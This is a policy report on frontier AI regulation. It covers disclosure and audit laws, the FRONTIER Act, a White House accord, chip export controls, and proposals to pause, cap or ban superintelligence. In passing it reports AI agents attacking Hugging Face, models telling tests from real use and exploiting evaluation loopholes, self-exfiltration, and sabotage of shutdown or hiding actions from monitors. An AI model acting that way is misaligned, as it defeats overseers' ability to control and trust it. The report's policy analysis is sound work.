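The verifier's test would be hard to apply. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree about whether to approve the same model if one put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and the other at one in a hundred, and neither could prove the other wrong.

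Congress has not voted on the bill. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one. Democrats will control both houses then, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

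### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX or their affiliates entered a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord leaves open whether these steps should become law "over time".

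CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since accepted deadlines for some of this work. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day.

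The accord could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But no regulator can fine a company that misses a deadline or hires a lenient auditor, and a company can leave the accord when its promises become expensive to keep. The signatories' plan to meet regularly to set standards also carries legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

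### How disclosure could prevent a catastrophe

Disclosure could lower the risk in three main ways. Officials who learn that a model can help design a weapon, or has escaped its developer's control, can warn other companies and prepare a response. Customers, investors and journalists can press a company whose published safeguards are worse than its rivals'. Employees who know about a danger can report it with less fear of losing their jobs. SB 53 protects staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that SB 315 also creates confidential reporting channels.

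Some of the most useful disclosures concern models that the public can't yet use, because a company may run its newest model internally for months, and an accident during that time could be serious. Illinois will require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of this risk. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

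Disclosure and audit rules can prevent a catastrophe only if the company notices the danger and reports it, and somebody then understands the report and acts in time. The table shows how the chance of success changes when a law improves one of these steps. The percentages are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Type of law | Company notices | Company reports | Somebody understands | Somebody acts in time | All four |
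|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 20% | 7% |
| With audits | 70% | 90% | 70% | 20% | 9% |
| With power to suspend a model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| With both | 70% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 31% |

In this example, audits add 2 percentage points when nobody can act on what they reveal, and 7 points when somebody can. The power to suspend models adds more than audits do because acting in time is the weakest step. If officials rarely understood the reports, hiring more technical staff would help most.

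Companies can also fail to notice a danger. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does little to speed up discovery. It could also discourage companies from looking, since they don't have to report what they haven't found. Required risk assessments and outside auditors reduce this incentive not to look.

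SB 53's new protections against retaliation also have gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on older, more general laws.

### What the laws have achieved so far

Only California's law and the European rules have been in force long enough to have had much effect, and there is little public evidence about them. California keeps individual incident reports confidential, and its first annual summary, which will leave out company names, is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't yet compare what companies reported with what happened.

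The number of published frameworks is poor evidence of SB 53's effect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before the law took effect. Some may have done so because they expected regulation, but several had published frameworks well before the bill passed. SB 53 probably did more to make existing frameworks enforceable than to prompt new ones.

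Companies can still weaken enforceable frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under SB 53, the state can't stop a company from making a change like this. But a company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so critics can see what it has withdrawn.

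Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing accidents and barely address how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but can't improve itself further. This might not meet any company's definition of an emergency, and the cloud providers and agencies that would have to respond might never have discussed such a case.

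Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would describe possible emergencies, and each organisation would file its planned actions, what would trigger them and the resources it had set aside. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. The current laws require companies to publish parts of such a plan, but cloud providers and power companies have no matching duty. He bases his argument on experience with nuclear safety and epidemics, and nobody has tested the registry on AI companies.

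### Paperwork without power

The most common complaint about SB 53 is that a company could publish an honest framework, follow it, report that its new model was dangerous, and still release the model. This is a fair description of the state laws, which mostly punish companies for failing to disclose or for breaking their own rules.

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* presents the law's lack of stronger powers as a deliberate choice. The state starts with standard disclosures, which give it evidence for later rules, and avoids freezing the development of a technology it doesn't yet understand. Legislators could learn from reports of real incidents which stricter rules would help and which would fail.

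But the information has value only if governments use it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can expose people to serious harm. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem by letting officials act on a report before Congress had agreed on a full set of rules.

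Another complaint, that AI companies write the rules for themselves, applies more to the frameworks than to SB 53 itself. The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. But each company decides what to promise in its framework. A company that promises little has less to fear from an auditor than one that sets strict limits, so the law may encourage vague wording. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting a federal official set minimum requirements for every framework.

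### Claims that are hard to check

Even an honest company may be wrong about its model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. An auditor who repeats the company's tests may miss it too. A clean audit therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe, though it does show that the company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately.

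Auditors also lack an agreed standard. At a December 2026 debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Mock orders are a clear test of DNA screening, but there is no equally clear test of whether a future AI model will stay under control.

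Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, raised a different worry at the same debate, that companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who criticises a client may lose the next contract. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but it may be worse in AI because there are so few possible clients. If only six companies need an audit, losing one could cost an auditing firm a sixth of its market.

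Licensing auditors would make it easier to exclude bad ones, and California's new validation process may also help. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the verifiers, and GAO would report to Congress every year on whether they were independent of the industry. A regulator could also assign auditors, with the companies paying into a common fund, so that no company could reward a lenient auditor.

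Yearly audits are also slow to find breaches of a framework. If breaches begin at random through the year, the average delay is about six months, and leading companies release several models in that time. Audits at fixed dates are therefore better at exposing bad habits than at stopping a particular dangerous release. This is a reason to prefer the continuous access that the federal bill would give verifiers.

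### The cost to companies

The state laws limit the cost by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties. If compliance and an audit cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would spend about 4% of its revenue on them. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04%, which is unlikely to decide whether American or foreign companies lead in AI.

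Industry groups worry more about many states passing different laws. Schruers's group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind. States enacted 131 in 2025, and only a few regulated frontier developers, so the figure provides very little evidence about the cost of SB 53.

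### Whether Congress should override the states

For more than a year, the White House and the technology industry have tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also describes a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules implicitly override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

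Political pressure has sometimes stopped legislation where the legal authority to block it was doubtful. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

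Congress can override state laws, but there is a dispute over how far it should. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them demand more. If Congress required a yearly audit, Illinois could require two a year only if the federal rule were a floor. The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

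The July bill would bar states from adding requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. In November she proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave stricter state laws in force and override weaker ones.

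Supporters of a ceiling reasonably argue for consistency. A company that has to report the same incident to several governments, with different deadlines and definitions, may spend time on forms that it should spend on the incident. The three state laws are similar enough that this is a modest problem today, but it would grow if twenty more states passed their own versions. Congress could solve much of it by letting companies send one report to every government that needs it.

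A ceiling is more dangerous because AI changes quickly. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and if Congress chose the wrong rules, states would have no way to correct them in the meantime. But the July bill is stronger than any state law, since it includes licensed verifiers and the power to suspend a model. Someone worried about catastrophe could reasonably accept a ceiling in return for those powers. It would be a bad trade if Congress weakened the federal duties during negotiations but kept the ceiling.

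According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association supports one possible division of authority, in which the federal government would oversee risks of national and international scope and states would govern the uses of AI in areas they already regulate. Catastrophic risk would then fall mainly to the federal government, which has not yet passed a law on it. Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, both doubted that Congress would do so within a year.

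### Direction, evidence and repeal

Disclosure rules would help at least slightly on most views of how an AI catastrophe might happen. They make it easier to see whether an American company is being careless, and whether a developer has tested its model for criminal misuse. They do little about a company that stays out of the American and European markets. But because complying costs so little, they are unlikely to help that company overtake its rivals, which makes them safer than the strict national rules that worried Muehlhauser.

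Disclosure and audit rules could still do harm. The public and legislators might take a published framework or a clean audit as proof of safety and lose interest in stronger measures. Disclosure could also lead competing developers to weaken their safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them, so a company might relax its own safeguards on learning that a rival lacked them. Published details might also help someone steal or misuse a model, although the laws let companies redact sensitive information.

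The evidence that disclosure helps people learn about the risk is stronger than the evidence that it reduces the risk. Nobody has shown that a framework, a report or an audit has prevented a serious AI accident. Researchers should soon be able to test whether companies report their incidents fully, by comparing those reports with incidents that journalists or victims revealed, and whether two auditors given the same records reach the same conclusions. California's first summary in 2027 and the Illinois audits in 2028 will provide some of the material for these tests.

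Most of these rules are easy to reverse. A state can amend a reporting law in its next session, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire unless the Secretary renewed it. People can back incident reporting and protection for staff with fair confidence, and audits with somewhat less until auditors have a standard to apply. A federal ceiling deserves more caution than any of these because removing it would take another act of Congress, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI safety.

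## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls can limit the chips available to AI companies that disclosure rules don't reach. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly for national security. People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether these controls make one less likely.

### Why governments control chips

Chips are easier to control than AI models or research ideas because they are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and supply with power. A trained model is a file that anyone with a copy can send abroad, and research ideas spread even more easily. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives that held their data. Nvidia could not legally sell them its best chips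 in China, but they had rented about 300 servers of Nvidia chips in Malaysia and planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

The industry also has very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. In December 2024 the United States also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. These controls limit China's ability to make its own AI chips, in addition to the existing limits on which chips it can buy.

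### How the rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its October 2022 rules restricted chips above certain performance levels. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, BIS tightened the rules a year later because companies were designing chips to fall just below the limits.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled exports of some trained models. The Trump administration announced in May, days before the rule took effect, that it would not enforce it, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

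Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. The government restricted it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In December, President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful, in return for a 25% fee. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), officials saw this as a compromise. They did not want to send China Nvidia's newest chips, but thought that sending none would help Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

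In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of export applications. It required an independent American laboratory to test the chips and capped each product's exports to China and Macau at half its American sales.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. But Chinese regulators, who wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, withheld approval for large imports. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. That month, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

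On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

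The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Congress has not passed that bill.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

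The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but most are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. Assuming 150,000 did, the total would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggled chips and 1.5 million if they detect 10%.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it happened, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

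China gets about as much AI computing power from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips supply 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22%. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models.

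China makes few AI chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind through 2030. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that China could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if it devoted all its advanced chipmaking capacity to them. For now, a shortage of fast memory limits how many finished chips Huawei can make from these processors.

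### How far behind Chinese models are

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Researchers estimate that the gap would be about 13 months if it depended only on computing power. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap.

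The controls almost certainly account for some of this lag, since Chinese companies have gone to great trouble and expense to get around them. Nobody can say exactly how much, because we can't observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the scarcity of chips probably also encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, many of which they published.

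Enforcement seems to make a difference. When Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some smugglers may have found other routes. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of rented computing power that the November rule stops would set China's access to frontier levels of computing back a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back five or six months. If distillation still closed half the gap, the delay in models would be closer to three months.

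BIS may not have the staff to enforce the rule fully. It had eight export-control officers posted around the world in 2025 and expects 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025 one of them went to check a company's servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse. According to an indictment, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China.

### National security and existential risk

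The national security case for export controls is that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces and help an authoritarian government overtake the democracies in AI. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control. By this standard, the controls succeed if the United States stays ahead, whatever American companies do with their lead.

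Export controls can improve American security while doing little to reduce the risk of extinction, which also depends on how American developers use a longer lead. Suppose controls extend that lead from six months to twelve. If developers spend four of the extra months testing their systems, the risk of losing control of one may fall. If they carry on as before, they will reach dangerous systems as soon as they would have without controls, and only their competitors will be delayed.

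Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

The arguments about existential risk rest on several claims that future events could help to test.

| Controls are said to | Because | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the risk | They lengthen the American lead | Chinese models stay six months behind even after China loses most rented and smuggled chips |
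| Lower the risk | American developers will use a longer lead to take more care | The lead grows and they release models as fast as before |
| Lower the risk | China will be readier to accept a treaty | China offers no concessions in return for chips |
| Raise the risk | They create mistrust that prevents cooperation | China makes and keeps safety agreements while controls tighten |
| Raise the risk | They make the race faster | Chinese developers slow down and American ones do not speed up |
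| Raise the risk | They push China to build a supply chain that no one else can restrict | China builds it just as fast when it can buy American chips |

### The case that controls lower the risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thinks democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as the American lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

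The weak point in the case for export controls is the assumption that the US would use its lead for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who favoured stricter controls how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead, they will never feel able to use the one they have. The argument would be stronger if its supporters named a lead, such as 12 months, at which they would accept a slowdown.

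The United States may also have more room to slow down than the lead suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too. This makes tighter controls less necessary for a slowdown, although the argument relies partly on China remaining short of chips.

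A longer lag between American and Chinese models could help even if American developers never slowed down. Chinese companies publish most of their best models for anyone to download, so a dangerous ability that appears first in a restricted American model may become freely available about six months later. A longer lag would give governments and companies more time to repair software or improve DNA screening.

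80,000 Hours also expects tighter controls to strengthen the United States' position if it ever seeks an AI treaty with China. This is plausible, but the United States can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to relax them, and relaxing them would shorten its lead.

### The case that controls raise the risk

China's government resents the controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, which had asked Washington to stop selling chips to China. The American and Chinese leaders still met in Shenzhen within days of the November rule. It is too early to know whether the rule will make an agreement on AI harder to reach.

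Controls could speed up the race if China responded to a large American lead with a crash programme. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react to such a lead, and whether the United States would still control AI that powerful. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he could support controls and still worry about a race, because the race that concerned him was one between evenly matched countries. Early reports slightly support Amodei's view. According to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, several Chinese laboratories are extending the time between releases from six months to a year or more. This is weak evidence, because laboratories might delay releases while working just as hard.

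Chips that China can't use mostly go to American customers, which could speed up American developers, though probably only slightly. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of frontier computing. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, so moving all of China's rented computing to American companies would give them about 5% of the world total. China would lose a third of the computing it can use for frontier training.

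The supply-chain objection is harder to dismiss. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
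| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls cause fast growth and looser ones would have kept it slow, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Under strict controls, China would then also have an industry that Washington couldn't restrict, and a future treaty would lose one of its main means of enforcement.

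Beijing's reluctance to import H200s is evidence against this objection, because China chose to protect its own industry even when American chips were available. Critics can reply that three years of controls had taught China not to depend on American suppliers. Even if they are right, offering the chips now may not restore that dependence.

### How confident to be in chip controls

Chip controls help most if the main danger is a Chinese developer causing a catastrophe or someone misusing a Chinese model, because they delay both. They help less if the main danger is an American company losing control of its system, since their effect then depends on how that company uses its lead. If the main danger is a war between great powers, an overwhelming American advantage could raise the risk by alarming China. It is therefore unclear whether chip controls reduce or increase existential risk overall.

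There is fairly good evidence that export controls reduce China's computing power, and some evidence that they hold back its AI models. The argument that controls reduce existential risk depends most on the claim that a longer American lead makes people take more care, but there is almost no evidence that it has done so.

The US government can change the rules quickly, as it did three times with the H20 and H200, but it can't always reverse their effects. Lifting the controls would not close the factories China has built or restore its trust in American suppliers. Chip sales are also hard to undo because the buyer can use the chips for years.

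Enforcing the existing limits has broader support than tightening them. Rhodium Group considers action against smuggling and unregulated rental necessary whether Washington wants to deny China computing power or bargain with access to it, since neither works if Chinese companies can get it anyway. Nvidia now requires foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that verifies the chips' location, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Congress may make location checks compulsory through the annual defence bill. Someone concerned mainly with existential risk can support these steps with moderate confidence, but has good reason to ask for a plan for using the lead before supporting stricter limits.

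## Slowing or halting frontier AI development

Some supporters of chip controls want the United States to use its lead over China to slow down. Other campaigners want AI companies to slow down or stop whatever China does. Their proposals take four main forms. A temporary pause stops companies from training more powerful models for a set time, or until regulators finish some task. A conditional slowdown restricts development only once an agreed sign of danger appears, such as a model that resists being shut down. A cap limits how capable any developer's models may be, though the limit can be raised later. A ban forbids building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields.

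Someone can support one of these policies and oppose another. A six-week delay at one company and a permanent worldwide ban have very different downsides and need very different enforcement.

### From an open letter to a Senate bill

In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, names Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the labs refused, but the labs carried on. In 2025 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed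 that developers could build it safely.

A bill drafted by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) in March quoted both appeals and would have stopped construction of new AI data centres. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had written, but such bills rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

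Pressure then came from inside the industry. AI company staff published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Two members of Congress had also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493, on 23 September. Several AI company employees endorsed it. One, a Google DeepMind engineer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of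 the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach", Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Neither company proposed stopping development altogether.

| Proposal | Example | Who would enforce it | How a breach would come to light |
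|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | 2023 open letter | The companies, or governments if they refused | A large training run or a new model |
| Conditional slowdown | AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Audits, operating data and site inspections |
| Cap on capability | OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 | Nobody named | Companies' published measurements |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders-Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Monitoring of advanced models from training onwards |

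### Temporary pauses

Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company also postponed some releases and limited its own use of one advanced model. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

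OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and what would count as enough progress. An outsider would have trouble telling whether either had resumed early.

If every American developer delayed by six weeks, as Anthropic did, American models would lose about a fifth of their six-and-a-half-month lead over Chinese ones. Several such delays would eliminate the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

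The Sanders-Casar bill contains a compulsory pause as well as a ban. It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That condition could make the pause very long, because a president who disliked the department could leave posts empty, or the Senate could refuse to confirm nominees.

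### Slowdowns that depend on danger signs

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain incidents. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, these include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first reduce a system's computing power or disable one ability.

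Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is much more than the fines in the state disclosure laws, but a company with revenue of $50 billion a year could still afford it for a while, because it is about 15% of a day's revenue.

According to Anadolu, the bill covers a company only if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A company could therefore lose control of a new model during internal testing without triggering the bill, even though the incident that prompted it involved experimental models.

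Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises different objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that officials could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient instead of competing on safety. Delay is a problem in an attack that takes minutes, but it matters less when a developer still wants to release a model that has behaved badly in several tests.

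Amodei proposes a slowdown that would take effect before an incident. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each wait were added to its normal development time.

| Normal time per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
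|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 12.0 | 8.2 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait has little effect while development is slow. If AI begins to speed up its own development, which is the situation Amodei wants time to examine, the wait cuts the pace by three-quarters. Companies would have an incentive to call each new model a minor update, so the rule needs a test for which models count as much more capable.

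### A cap on capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even an AI system that shares human aims could slip out of control if people no longer understood it. They want the industry to agree on limits that would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

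OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

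Perplexity is useful because developers can measure it during training, before they have a finished product. But OpenAI wants to limit how far models surpass people, and perplexity does not compare the two. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who suggested the idea on 22 November, admits that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay under the cap and still make its model more capable by letting it reason for longer. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

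The proposal, which Altman called a "high-level idea", leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block training or release, which would let them enforce a limit. Without a law, a shared limit would also carry the same antitrust risk as the White House accord.

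### A ban on superintelligence

Which systems a ban covers depends on its wording. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, a ban with the summary's wording would have covered a product already on sale. The bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

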